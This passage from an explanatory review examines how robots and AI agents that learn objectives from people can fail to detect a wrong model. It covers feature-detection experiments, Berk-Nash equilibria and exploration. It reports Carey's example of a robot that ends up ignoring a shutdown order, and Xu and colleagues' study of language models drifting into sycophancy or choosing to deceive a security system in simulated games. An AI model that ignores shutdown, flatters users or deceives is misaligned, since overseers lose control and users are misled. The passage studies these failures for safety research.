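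A broad model of the person can hide a wrong objective. A narrow model makes the misfit easier to see, but it also leads the robot to misread whatever the model leaves out. If the model assumes that the person knows which drinks are available, the robot will mistake her belief about the coffee machine for a preference for tea. Giving the robot more objectives to consider would then remove the sign of misfit without correcting the mistake, so a broad set of objectives can hide a wrong model of the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, if the reward function is unrestricted, a standard model of noisy choice can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. The inferred reward is well defined but need not be the person's own.

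Outside information can ease this trade-off. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes earlier work that used tasks with known rewards to estimate how noisy people's choices are or what mistaken beliefs they hold. Its own method learns from many examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, without an explicit human model. For the drink robot, a designer could pay the person to order coffee in a trial and count her mistakes. If she made almost none, the robot could no longer attribute 40 evening teas to carelessness. But the paper's method assumes that behaviour in the examples comes from the same distribution as behaviour in use, and a person may choose more carefully when she is being paid than when she orders a drink at home.

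## Have robots detected that what people want is missing from their models?

Robots have detected this in a few small experiments, in which researchers left something out of the robot's model and tested whether the robot would notice. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a robot that takes orders. In each round, a simulated person orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has ten features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights but doesn't always order the best action. How often she errs depends on a parameter, β, which is set to 0.5. The robot must estimate the weights from her orders.

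A robot whose model has the right features should sometimes disobey, because after enough orders it knows how much weight the person gives each feature well enough to correct her mistakes. Milli and colleagues compared this robot's reward with that of a robot that always obeyed. A robot that lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than the obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, and still did better than the obedient robot. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

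### A test based on first orders

Their detector is for a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. Such a robot has no prior and simply picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. After a single order, it almost always obeys. If any weights make the ordered action the best one, multiplying those weights by a large number brings the probability of the order close to one. The best-fitting weights therefore make the ordered action the best, and the robot carries it out. (The researchers cap the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always fit better.)

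The exception is a "dominated" order, which tells the robot to take an action that no weights make the best. Suppose two features describe three actions, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action is worse than one of the other two, unless all three tie. If the robot's features are right and dominated orders are rare, the robot should nearly always be willing to follow the first order it receives.

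The detector has the robot obey the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each order, the robot estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed given those weights. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of the ten, it concludes that it probably lacks features and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate, based on all the orders so far. In the simulations, a robot with this detector earned more than one without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

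The test depends on maximum likelihood, because a Bayesian robot with complete features may still disobey an order if its prior counts strongly enough against it. Milli and colleagues point out that using the average or the peak of the posterior doesn't guarantee obedience to a first order, and they find it unclear what simple property could take its place. A robot that uses maximum likelihood also takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, so a wrong β can't cause a false alarm.

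The test detects large gaps better than small ones. If the robot's model includes only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best. Most orders are for one of the other eight actions, so they fail the test. But if the model includes nine of the ten features and their values are random, every action is best under some set of weights. Every order then passes, and the robot never detects the missing feature. Missing one feature probably does little harm in the simulation, where every feature matters equally on average, but in a home the missing feature could be the one that matters most.

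### Two actions recorded as one

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the detector would miss however much harm the error caused. In every round, a person orders a robot to take the better of two actions. Because of a programming error, the robot records both as the same action, and whenever it decides to take that action, it takes the worse one. It sees her give the same order every time, so it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. After the trial period, it takes the worse action in every round. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore that order permanently.

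The drink robot could easily make the same error, though this is a worked argument and not an experiment. Suppose its log recorded both coffee and tea as "hot drink", and the robot always brought tea. A person who wanted coffee would appear to order what the robot expected. No check on the log could reveal the mistake, because the log doesn't distinguish the two drinks. Adding objectives would not help, since every objective would have to give coffee and tea the same score.

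### From pedestrians to pushes

Another line of experiments grew out of work by Fisac, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues on robots that share space with pedestrians. Bobu and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper on demonstrations and corrections that the robot in this work assumes a pedestrian usually moves efficiently towards one of a few known places. If she heads somewhere else, her steps look unlikely for every known destination, and the robot becomes less confident in its predictions. In the usual human model, the robot does this by lowering β, which spreads the predictions over more paths.

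That robot only has to predict the pedestrian and stay out of her way. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to a robot arm that learns its own objective from a person's pushes. They assumed that people push no harder than they need to, so if a much gentler push would have produced the same change in every feature the robot knows, the person was probably trying to change something else.

This reasoning leads to a formula for β. Write u for the push and ‖u‖² for its effort, the sum of the squared forces. The push changes the arm's path and so its feature totals, Φ. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides which feature totals she wants and then chooses among the pushes that produce them:

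P(u | Φ, β) is proportional to exp(−β × λ × ‖u‖²)

λ sets how much effort matters to the person. The weights θ do not appear, because pushes that produce the same feature totals score equally under every objective the robot can represent. So the robot can judge how efficient a push was before it knows what the person wants.

Now let u* be the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature totals. After an approximation, the part of the log-probability that depends on β is

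(k ÷ 2) × ln(β) − β × λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. This expression is largest at

β = k ÷ (2 × λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

so β is low when the person spent much more effort than she needed to.

In a simplified example, a push has two directions, so k = 2, and λ = 1. The robot's model includes only the distance to the table. A person pushes the arm one unit down and three units sideways, an effort of 1² + 3² = 10. Pushing one unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with an effort of 1, so β = 2 ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 0.11. A push of one unit down and only 0.1 sideways takes an effort of 1.01, which gives a β of 100. If the model also included the distance to the person, the sideways part of the first push would change a feature in the model. The gentlest equivalent push would then have to include that sideways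 part, and β would be high.

The value of β means little by itself, because it depends on λ and on the units of force. Bobu and colleagues therefore calibrated it on pushes whose purpose they knew, and recorded which values came from pushes about known features and which from pushes about unknown ones. For a new push, the robot combines this record with the change in the features to get w, the probability that the push concerned something it knows. It then updates its weights by

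new θ = old θ − α × w × (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path)

With w = 1, this is the ordinary rule. Detection is not entirely from within, because during calibration the researchers told the robot which earlier pushes were about unknown features. After that, the robot judges new pushes by itself.

### Experiments with pushes

Bobu and colleagues collected these pushes by asking 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. Each person tried to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers computed β as if the robot knew only some of the features, so the same push could count as relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another.

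Relevant pushes had a significantly higher average β than irrelevant ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Irrelevant pushes had values close to zero, while the values for relevant pushes varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others. This comparison of averages does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push. By a standard conversion, relevance accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β, although that figure can understate how well β separates the two groups, because its values are so skewed. The irrelevant pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not mean to teach it.

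In a second study, another 12 people corrected the arm while it learned. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants first saw the arm's default path and the path they should teach it. Each participant worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept β fixed and so treated every push as fully reliable.

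The researchers measured regret as the difference in feature totals between the desired path and the path the arm took. When the relevant feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584), so the added caution did no measurable harm.

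Participants also noticed significantly less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected because a robot that ignores a push to correct the cup's angle still has an objective that leaves the angle out. The method prevented the robot from learning something false about the table, but the cup's angle remained wrong unless the person kept correcting it.

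These studies also made detection easier than it would be in a home. The features were few and easy to understand. The researchers told people what to correct and calibrated the method on the same kinds of corrections they later tested.

### Experiments with demonstrations

In a 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. It combined 19 ways of weighting them with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and all 171 combinations had the same prior probability. The robot updated these probabilities after each demonstration. If the most probable β is low for every weighting, the robot can raise an alarm.

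The researchers collected 12 demonstrations in each of four cases, in which people moved a cup from a shelf to just above a table.

| What people tried to show | Did the robot know the feature? | Inference from one demonstration | Inference from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Right weighting with high β in 10 of 12 cases | Right weighting, with a lower but still fairly high β |
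| Keep away from the person's body | No | Low β for every weighting | Low β for every weighting |
| Keep away from the body, from another starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some cases, low β in others | Low β, with some preference for "avoid the laptop" |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | No clear weighting | Right weighting with fairly high β |

The method worked as intended in the first two cases. In the third, some people's paths around their own bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. Other people's paths avoided their bodies but ignored the laptop, and these demonstrations revealed that something was missing from the robot's model.

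The fourth case came close to a false alarm. The table feature sums the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the best demonstration lowers the cup immediately and keeps it low. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural, so the robot judged their demonstrations careless, even though its model included the feature they had in mind. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a faulty model of human behavior. The same joint-testing problem affects the drink robot.

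### Why the robot needs varied input

The third case illustrates what Bobu and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, which is that a rich hypothesis class can explain almost any single input. A robot with a larger class therefore needs more input. For a rough estimate of how much more, suppose every hypothesis is wrong, and each has a 50% chance of fitting any new demonstration, independently of the other demonstrations. With 19 hypotheses, 11 demonstrations are enough to bring the chance that any hypothesis fits them all below 1%. With a million hypotheses, it takes 27. The number grows this slowly because the demonstrations are assumed to be independent. If the person always starts from the same place and the laptop never moves, a hypothesis that fits the first demonstration will probably fit the rest. A hundred similar demonstrations could be less useful than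 two from different starting positions.

The robot therefore needs situations in which its hypotheses make different predictions from the person's true objective. It doesn't know that objective, so it can only vary the conditions and see whether its best explanation still works. Bobu and colleagues say researchers still need to study how a robot should ask for varied input.

### Asking for a missing feature

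A robot that merely ignores what it can't explain will never learn what the person wanted. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature if its confidence β falls below a threshold after a push. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the longer list to update its weights from the push it couldn't explain.

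The person teaches the feature through "feature traces". To teach the robot about a laptop, she places its hand above the laptop, where the feature is strong, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. She repeats this in several directions. The robot trains a neural network φ to give higher values to earlier points on each trace, using the same kind of noisy-choice formula as before:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

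Each trace provides many comparisons, because every point on it can be compared with every later point. The traces in the reward-learning experiments averaged 39 points, and a trace of that length gives 741 comparisons. The training also encourages the network to give similar values to the starting points of all the traces, and similar values to their end points.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third, which was the laptop, the table or the distance a person likes to keep. Their method learned a reward closer to the true one in all three tasks, although the demonstrations contained more data points than the traces. They then asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach the same three features to a simulated arm. The resulting features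 were much closer in accuracy to features taught by experts than to random ones.

These experiments tested whether people can teach a feature, not whether the robot detects that one is missing. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. In a home, the robot would have to rely on the person to know what had bothered her. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate. If she had only pushed the robot clumsily, the alarm would be false and she would have no missing feature to teach.

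*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn from demonstrations before they start work. In this version, the person teaches every feature separately at the start, so the robot doesn't have to notice that a feature is missing.

Feature traces can also leave the robot unsure which object the person means. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup next to a laptop and recorded traces that moved the arm away from both. None of the four models they tested learned that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. From these traces, one model learned a feature close to the true one. Two learned to avoid too large an area, and the original 2020 method could not connect the feature with the laptop.

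This directly provides the varied input that the correlated demonstrations lacked, because moving a single object rules out explanations that involve the others. But Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and did not test how people would choose what to move. Their method also starts after someone has decided that the robot needs a new feature.

### Neglected features and missing ones

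In some recent work, robots look for features that people failed to teach properly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, because a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pay little attention to a nearby laptop. A feature's value should be similar in all her demonstrations if she controls it carefully, and vary widely if she ignores it.

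The robot compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either does or does not pay attention to the feature. High variation could mean that the person does not care about the laptop or that they forgot about it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, the robot usually recovered the true reward faster this way than by asking about features chosen at random.

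In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues measured how further demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned before asking. These effects are small but statistically significant. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. The study therefore tests whether naming the feature helps people teach the robot, not whether the robot can find the feature itself.

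More importantly, the method assumes that the feature is already on the robot's list. The robot can discover that a person neglected the distance to the laptop only because it measures that distance in every demonstration. The woman wants the arm to stay away from her body, but a robot that does not measure its distance from her would not ask her about it. In statistical terms, the problem is still M-closed.

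A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), keeps this assumption. The robot shows the person two paths and asks which one they prefer, which takes less effort than another demonstration. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, treats the weights of neglected ones as unknown, and assumes that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. In simulation, this improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

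The language model can create a new blind spot by wrongly judging a feature irrelevant, because the robot then starts out believing that the feature hardly matters. When the robot also tells the person which features to consider, it assumes that the others don't influence her answer. Her answers then can't correct the mistake, even if she ignores the instruction and chooses a path because of that feature.

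### Robots with general abilities

All these robots had short lists of features and a narrow task. A household robot built on a large neural network may have no explicit list from which a researcher could remove a feature to see what happens. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) describe making such a robot "know when it doesn't know" as an open problem. Andrea Bajcsy, who worked on the experiments with pushes, co-wrote the paper.

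Sinha and colleagues explain why older methods are hard to transfer. One common method is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, but this takes too much computation with very large models. Another is to compare a new situation with the training data, but robot builders rarely have access to all the data behind the models they use. Even with access, it is unclear what would count as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. The robot also has to work out which uncertainty matters for its task.

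More general abilities would not remove the problem Carey described, because the robot's sensors also limit what it can distinguish. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that has no sense of smell and so can't detect spoiled milk before serving it. If fresh and spoiled milk look the same to the robot, it will record both as milk. It could then predict perfectly that a person will ask for milk every morning and still serve her spoiled milk she would never have chosen.

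## Can an agent's own choices hide its error from it?

An agent can miss an error that its sensors would easily pick up, because it never takes the action that would reveal it. If a robot believes a person dislikes tea, it won't bring her any, so it won't see her enjoy it. A robot without a sense of smell, by contrast, can't detect spoiled milk whatever it does.

Suppose a new drink robot doesn't wait for orders. It brings a person one cup at a time and records whether she drinks it. It has two hypotheses about her tastes, and both are wrong:

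| | Chance that she drinks coffee | Chance that she drinks tea |
|---|---|---|
| "Likes coffee" | 60% | 20% |
| "Likes tea" | 20% | 60% |
| The truth | 60% | 90% |

If the robot brings only coffee, she drinks 60% of the cups, exactly as the "likes coffee" hypothesis predicts. The robot grows more confident in this hypothesis, so it keeps bringing coffee. It underestimates her liking for tea by 70 percentage points, but no check on its log can reveal this error because it has never brought her tea.

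### Berk-Nash equilibrium

In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave a general definition of such a resting point, which they called a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It combines Berk's theorem, that beliefs settle on the hypotheses closest to the truth, with John Nash's idea of a situation in which nobody sees a reason to act differently. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the concept to AI systems. The definition has four steps:

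1. Take a strategy π, which gives the share of the time the agent spends on each action.
2. For each hypothesis θ, compute its average KL divergence from the truth under that strategy: the sum over actions a of π(a) × D(true outcomes of a, outcomes of a predicted by θ).
3. Keep the hypotheses for which this average is smallest.
4. Look for a belief over those hypotheses under which every action in the strategy is optimal. If there is one, the strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

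The second step gives zero weight to any action the agent never takes, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about that action without penalty.

If a robot always brings coffee, the divergence is 0 nats per cup for "likes coffee" and 0.382 for "likes tea". "Likes coffee" fits better, and a robot that believes it will keep bringing coffee, so this is an equilibrium. Always bringing tea is also an equilibrium. The divergences are then 1.146 for "likes coffee" and 0.226 for "likes tea", so the robot believes "likes tea" and keeps bringing tea.

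Only the first of these is also a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's predictions are exactly right for every action it takes. In the second, the robot expects her to drink 60 of every 100 cups of tea, but she drinks about 90, six standard deviations more. A check of the robot's predictions would therefore raise an alarm only when it was bringing the better drink.

### Comparing the model with a rival

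The robot might still escape if it compared its model with another one. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asked which wrong models survive such comparisons. (The *American Economic Review* published the article in 2026 as *Robust Misspecified Models*.) Ba's agent acts on one model at a time and keeps a rival in reserve. After each outcome it computes the Bayes factor:

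λ = P(data | rival model) ÷ P(data | current model)

Each probability is an average over the hypotheses in that model, weighted by their priors. The agent switches to the rival if λ rises above a threshold α, and switches back if λ falls below 1 ÷ α. α is greater than 1, so the agent needs some evidence before it switches. Statisticians commonly recommend a threshold of 20.

Ba calls a model globally robust if, against every possible rival, the agent has some chance of ending up with it for good. The rivals include the true model. A wrong model can be globally robust if it meets two conditions:

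- It has a self-confirming equilibrium, and an agent that used only this model would have some chance of eventually taking only the actions in that equilibrium.
- Its prior gives the hypotheses that support this equilibrium a total probability of more than 1 ÷ α.

The first condition is the same for every threshold the agent might use for switching models. If the current model keeps predicting worse than the true model, the evidence for the true model will eventually pass any threshold.

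The second condition is needed because the agent might switch before it reaches the equilibrium. Suppose the current model includes a hypothesis with prior probability p that perfectly predicts the results of the actions the agent takes. The current model's probability for the data is then at least p times the true model's, so the Bayes factor in favour of the true model cannot exceed 1 ÷ p. If p is more than 1 ÷ α, the Bayes factor never reaches the threshold α.

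The drink robot's model meets both conditions. With equal priors, the true model's Bayes factor cannot exceed 2 as long as the robot brings only coffee. If it brought only tea, the factor would reach 20 after roughly ten cups. Which happens depends on chance, but if the robot starts with coffee and she drinks the first cup, Ville's inequality implies at least a two in three chance that it never brings tea.

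Ba also proves that if a model has no suitable self-confirming equilibrium, some very similar model can replace it, for example one whose predictions are all slightly closer to the truth. The agent can therefore discover this kind of error without thinking of the true model, but it must be free to change its model in any direction. If it considers only rivals of a particular form, a wrong model can survive even though its predictions are visibly wrong.

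### The overconfident artist

Ba's main example is an artist who chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales are (a + talent) × demand, and his payoff is his sales minus a × (a + 0.5) for the effort. His true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1, which gives him an average payoff of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. He is certain of how talented he is, though he may be wrong, and he infers demand from his sales.

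Suppose an artist's sales equal (effort + talent) × demand. His talent is 1 and demand is 2, but he believes his talent is 2. His sales disappoint him, so he concludes that demand is low and works less, which lowers his estimate of demand further. He ends up making no effort and believing that demand is 1. His model then predicts sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches his actual sales of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. The model would be wrong at any other level of effort. For an effort of 1, it predicts sales of 3, when the true figure is 4. Because he makes no effort, he never sees this error, and he loses half a unit in every period. With a threshold of 20, his model is globally robust if he initially gives a demand of 1 a probability above 5%.

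An underconfident artist believes his talent is 0. At an effort of 1 he sells 4, infers a demand of 4 and decides to work harder. At an effort of 2 he sells 6, infers a demand of 3 and decides to work less. His error therefore keeps him moving between the two efforts, and no single level of demand explains both results. As this evidence builds up, he switches to a model with the correct talent.

The overconfident artist could discover his mistake by trying an effort of 1 for a while, but Ba's agent never takes an action to find out which model is better. An earlier version of *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* defends this assumption for complex environments where switching models is rare. It gives the example of someone who believes the earth is flat and never tests the idea, but might change his mind after talking to an old friend.

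Making the agent readier to switch models is unsafe, because it can also abandon a correct one. Ba's *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025) analyses a reader who chooses between a left-wing, a moderate and a right-wing news outlet when the truth is moderate. The reader starts with a correct model that allows for all three possibilities, while a rival model allows only for left and right. If the reader begins almost certain that the truth is left-wing, the correct model combined with that belief fits the reports worse than the rival does, because the rival happens to predict the left-wing outlet's reports exactly. As the reader's initial certainty approaches 100%, so does the probability of ending up with the rival model permanently.

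The appendix also covers an agent that compares only the best-fitting hypothesis in each model, without weighting by the prior. A rival model with enough hypotheses can then displace any model, including a correct one, because one of the rival's hypotheses will fit the chance patterns in the data.

### Discarding the evidence

An agent may also receive data that would expose its mistake but ignore them. Gagnon-Bartsch and co-authors studied people who have a correct alternative in mind but, in Ba's summary, attend only to data that are relevant to their decisions under their current model. In this setting the data do not depend on what the person does, so this way of missing an error is different from the artist's.

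Suppose, for example, that the first drink robot, which took orders, has a clock but not much memory. Neither of its candidate objectives refers to the hour, so its posterior depends only on the numbers of coffees and teas ordered. By its own reasoning, it loses nothing if it keeps these two totals and deletes the times. But the times were the only evidence that the person's choice depended on the hour.

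Adding the right objective to the robot's list later would not undo this, because the old log would lack the times needed to support that objective. The robot would have to start collecting times again. Keeping even a small random sample of complete records would help, because the choice of what to keep would then not depend on the model that may be wrong.

### Language models in a simulated trap

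Xu and colleagues use Berk-Nash equilibrium to explain sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users who are wrong. In their theory, the agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct her, and it wants her approval. She approves of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The agent assumes that these two probabilities add up to one: if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. Its best estimate depends on how often it agrees:

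θ = (share of agreement) × p_S + (share of honesty) × (1 − p_H)

Suppose a person approves of agreement 70% of the time and of honesty 90% of the time, but the agent assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. An agent that always agrees correctly learns the 70% rate, but it then expects her to approve of honesty only 30% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that starts out honest stays honest. If she instead approves of agreement 20% of the time and of honesty 40% of the time, the agent switches back and forth, because whichever it tries, it comes to expect more approval from the other. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if she approves of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

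Xu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that knows both probabilities, which is honest whenever honesty wins more approval. Misspecification explains only part of the difference, because an agent that estimated the two probabilities separately could also get stuck if it started with a low estimate for honesty and never tried being honest.

In their second theory, honesty has a payoff of 10, successful deception 100, and getting caught deceiving −100. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below (100 − 10) ÷ (100 + 100) = 45%. The agent can represent only a limited range of chances. Whatever the true risk, it always deceives if the whole range is below 45% and never does if the whole range is above 45%. If the range includes values on both sides, both actions can persist, though only honesty is an equilibrium when the true risk is above 45%.

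Of the two extreme agents, only the overconfident one could notice its error. Suppose it can't imagine a risk above 10% and is caught in eight of ten attempts to deceive. Under its own model, the probability of eight or more failures is at most 4 in 10 million. The agent could see its error from its own log, and the error persists only because the agent runs no check. The pessimistic agent never deceives, so it would have no evidence of its error even if the true risk were zero.

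To test both theories, Xu and colleagues placed six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families, released in 2024 and 2025, in simulated versions of these games. The models' weights stayed fixed, and they could learn only from a record of their last ten actions and rewards in the prompt. In the sycophancy game, a user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree with her or correct her. The prompt told it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". The researchers did ten runs of 50 steps at each point on a 10 × 10 grid of approval rates and counted the model's choices in the last ten steps.

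The results roughly matched the theory. The models were almost always honest when approval was high for honesty and low for agreement. When approval was high for both, the runs varied widely, and some models stuck with agreement. When approval was low for both, the models switched most often between the two.

These results support the theory only weakly, because the researchers measured actions and not beliefs. A learner that repeated an action after approval and switched after a failure would also stick with one action when both usually succeeded and alternate when both usually failed. Also, because the record is short, it contains no evidence about honesty after ten agreements in a row, so even a learner with a correct model might not return to honesty. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could have asked the models how much approval they expected for the action they were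 not taking.

The deception experiment is even weaker evidence, because the prompts supplied the beliefs. The overconfident prompt said that the model's risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90% and said safety was the model's highest priority. Models given the overconfident prompt nearly always chose to exploit a security system, even when they were certain to get caught, while those given the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. This shows that the models followed their instructions, but not that training gives models fixed beliefs of this kind or that such beliefs cause deception outside the game.

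A third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from experience but to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. Models given this prompt deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely once the risk passed 45%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should build agents that cannot represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This might prevent a particular harm, but the designer must choose the right beliefs to exclude, because the agent could not discover a mistake in that choice.

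### Choosing between hypotheses at random

Acting at random some of the time may not protect an agent from these traps. Thompson sampling is a popular method that works this way. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the best action under that hypothesis. If the drink robot gave "likes tea" a probability of 30%, it would bring tea 30% of the time.

In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyse what happens if none of the hypotheses is true. When there are two actions and two hypotheses, each recommending a different action, they find three possible outcomes, depending on which hypothesis each action's results favour. Their theorem is for normally distributed rewards, but the same reasoning applies to the drink robot. Each cup she drinks multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis that recommended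 it by 3, and each cup she refuses halves those odds. So if she drinks more than about 39% of the cups of a drink, its results on average favour the hypothesis that recommends it.

| How often she drinks coffee and tea | Coffee results favour | Tea results favour | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | "Likes coffee" | "Likes tea" | Settles on one drink, and chance decides which |
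| 60% and 30% | "Likes coffee" | "Likes coffee" | Settles on coffee |
| 30% and 10% | "Likes tea" | "Likes coffee" | Never settles, and brings coffee about 77% of the time |

The first row shows the original trap. Thompson sampling doesn't prevent it, because the robot brings tea less and less often as it becomes surer of "likes coffee". In the third row, the robot keeps bringing tea about 23% of the time, although coffee is always the better choice. In both cases, the total loss can grow in proportion to time. Dai and colleagues describe a firm that learns about demand while choosing between a high and a low price. The firm may settle on the wrong price, or keep switching between the two forever even though the market stays the same.

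The agent can at least notice its constant switching. If one of its hypotheses were true, its beliefs would normally settle, so beliefs that keep swinging after thousands of observations suggest that none is true. Lanzani has shown that an agent that hedges against misspecification can cycle too, so its behaviour alone would be a less reliable sign. But Dai and colleagues find that, under a mild symmetry assumption, endless movement among all the hypotheses becomes harder to sustain as the number of hypotheses grows. An agent with many hypotheses is therefore more likely to settle on one or a few of them and lose this warning sign.

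### When exploration helps

A more deliberate explorer chooses the observation from which it expects to learn most. The usual measure is the expected information gain of an experiment x with outcome y:

EIG(x) = the average of log P(y | θ, x) − log P(y | x)

The agent computes this average from its own hypotheses and probabilities, so it looks for evidence where its hypotheses disagree. Suppose both of the drink robot's hypotheses give a 10% chance that the person would drink cocoa, but she would actually drink it 95% of the time. The expected information gain from bringing cocoa is zero. The robot would have no reason to bring it, either to please her or to learn about her, and Thompson sampling would never choose it.

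Seeking information can also make predictions worse. Suppose an agent fits a straight line to measurements that follow the curve y = x², for x between 0 and 1. If a line were the right model, measuring at the two ends would be the best way to find its slope. With plenty of data from the ends alone, the agent learns the line y = x, which fits those data perfectly but is too high everywhere in between. Evenly spread measurements would lead it to y = x − 1/6. Over the whole range, the first line's average squared error is six times the second's. The agent also can't tell from the ends alone that the relationship is curved, which evenly spread data would reveal.

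Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break this kind of error into parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation in the agent's class for the situations it will face, and f̂ the function it has learned. The average squared error is then

average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f*) × (f̂ − f̄)

The first term comes from the limits of the class, and no choice of data can change it. The second comes from learning something other than the best approximation in the class. For the straight line, the first term is 1/180, the second is 1/36, and the third is zero.

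In more complicated models the third term can be positive or negative. Suppose the true chance that a person drinks tea is 90% and the best hypothesis overall puts it at 60%. If the robot has instead learned a hypothesis that puts it at 50%, the two errors add and the squared error for tea is 0.16. If the learned hypothesis puts it at 70%, the errors partly cancel and the squared error is 0.04. Tang and colleagues call these effects amplification and de-amplification.

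They also derive an upper limit on the error, which grows with the mismatch between the data the agent learns from and the situations it will face. If evenings make up 40% of the robot's working time but only 4% of its data, the mismatch is at least a factor of 10. More data with the same mix would not remove this factor. Their method therefore selects data that are informative, representative of later use and likely to offset the model's error. In their experiments it did better than methods that used either or both of the first two criteria. The third criterion is the hardest to apply, because it depends on the true function, which the agent doesn't know.

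Detecting an error requires less than correcting it. Suppose the drink robot believes "likes coffee" but brings tea for one cup in ten, chosen at random. Its posterior will still settle on "likes coffee", because tea would have to make up more than about 29% of the cups to change that. But checking its predictions for tea alone would soon reveal the error. After the robot has brought five cups of tea, there is a 92% chance that she has drunk at least four, compared with 0.7% if "likes coffee" were true. The occasional cup of tea therefore does little to reveal the error unless the robot checks its predictions for each drink separately, as well as updating its beliefs.

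Random trials of this kind suit a robot that serves drinks, because the worst result is a cold drink. They would be unreasonable for a robot arm that had to swing close to a person's face to learn whether she objects.

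## Does uncertainty about the objective keep an agent deferring when its hypotheses are wrong?

Asking for permission is usually safer than experimenting. A robot arm that plans to swing close to a person's face can announce the movement and wait for her to allow or stop it. If the arm always waited, a wrong objective would do much less harm, even if the arm never detected the error. A designer could program it to wait, but supporters of assistance games hope this will be unnecessary, because an agent that is unsure of its objective has its own reason to wait for someone who knows more.

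### The off-switch game

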